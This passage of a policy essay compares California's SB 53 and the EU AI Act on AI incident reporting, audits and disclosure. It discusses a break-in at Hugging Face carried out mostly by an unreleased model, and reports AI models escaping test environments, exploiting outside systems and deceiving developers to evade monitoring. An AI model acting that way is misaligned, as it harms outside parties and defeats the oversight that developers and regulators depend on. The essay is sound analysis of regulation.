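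California's recent history partly fits both views. On 18 November 2026, two years after the veto of SB 1047, the state published recommendations for independent testing, expanded incident reporting and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) links the recommendations to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Newsom had asked for empirical evidence in 2024, and he became much more willing to regulate once it existed. After the Hugging Face break-in, even OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

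The campaigners could reply that the evidence had this effect only because people had spent years explaining what it would mean and drafting measures in response. Several of the 2026 recommendations closely resemble parts of the bill that Newsom vetoed. It is hard to tell from a single case which explanation is right.

A government that is willing to act still needs evidence to choose among precautions. If a legislature hurriedly passes an ineffective law, the public pays for it and may believe the problem has been solved. A large developer's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule is good, since large companies can afford compliance costs that would hurt smaller rivals.

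More evidence or enthusiasm would not remove all of the delay, because some of it is procedural. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January. Faster routes include an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, and an executive order. Legislators could save time by agreeing on responses before the evidence arrives. For instance, a law could require a warning on a chatbot's health answers if two independent teams found that its current version missed more than a set percentage of emergencies. People who disagree about how likely that finding is could still agree on how to respond to it.

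### Legal duties in California and the EU

Both California and the EU now require developers to produce some of this evidence. California's main law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 as a narrower alternative to SB 1047. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

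The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for those whose models could pose large-scale risks. The European Commission's AI Office oversees compliance.

| Duty | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | Keep technical documentation for regulators, and publish a summary of the training data |
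| Grant access | No duty, though large developers must say how far outside evaluators were involved | The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it |
| Report incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay |

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, of the risks from models they use internally. This matters because an unreleased model carried out most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in.

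The break-in was the law's first major test, and the law did not cover it. California said that the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
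- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth definition is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

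The public has so far learned little from the incident reports. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, and the state's first summary, which will be anonymised, is due in 2027 at the earliest. The summaries of internal risks are also confidential. Outsiders can read the safety frameworks and the reports published with new models, but developers write these themselves and may redact them. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises the law for providing "disclosure of intentions" instead of requiring verified compliance.

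*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with 12 co-authors, takes a more favourable view. It describes SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because developers have to produce information that can guide later laws, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. It concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the 2025 report for Newsom that first set out the approach, and has since joined Anthropic, so the assessment is not wholly detached.

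The EU's reporting duty worked better for the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI reported to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the break-in reportable under the AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm that follows, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of essential services. An agent that escapes from a test and is caught before doing damage might fall outside the definition, although regulators could learn a great deal from it. The public learned most of the details of the break-in from OpenAI's disclosures and METR's investigation, which don't show what the legal duty alone would have produced.

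California has also passed two laws on auditing, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with approval criteria due by May 2027. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Moses points out that a developer can still decline to hire an auditor. The November recommendations would require independent testing during training and development as well as after release, but they are not yet law.

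Expanding incident reporting would probably be the cheapest of the proposed changes. A developer that has already investigated an escape can send the state its findings at little extra cost, and the state can use them even if nobody was hurt. However, the Office of Emergency Services could receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook an important one. A short standard form would make the reports easier to sort and compare, and the state could then ask for a full account of the few that looked most serious.
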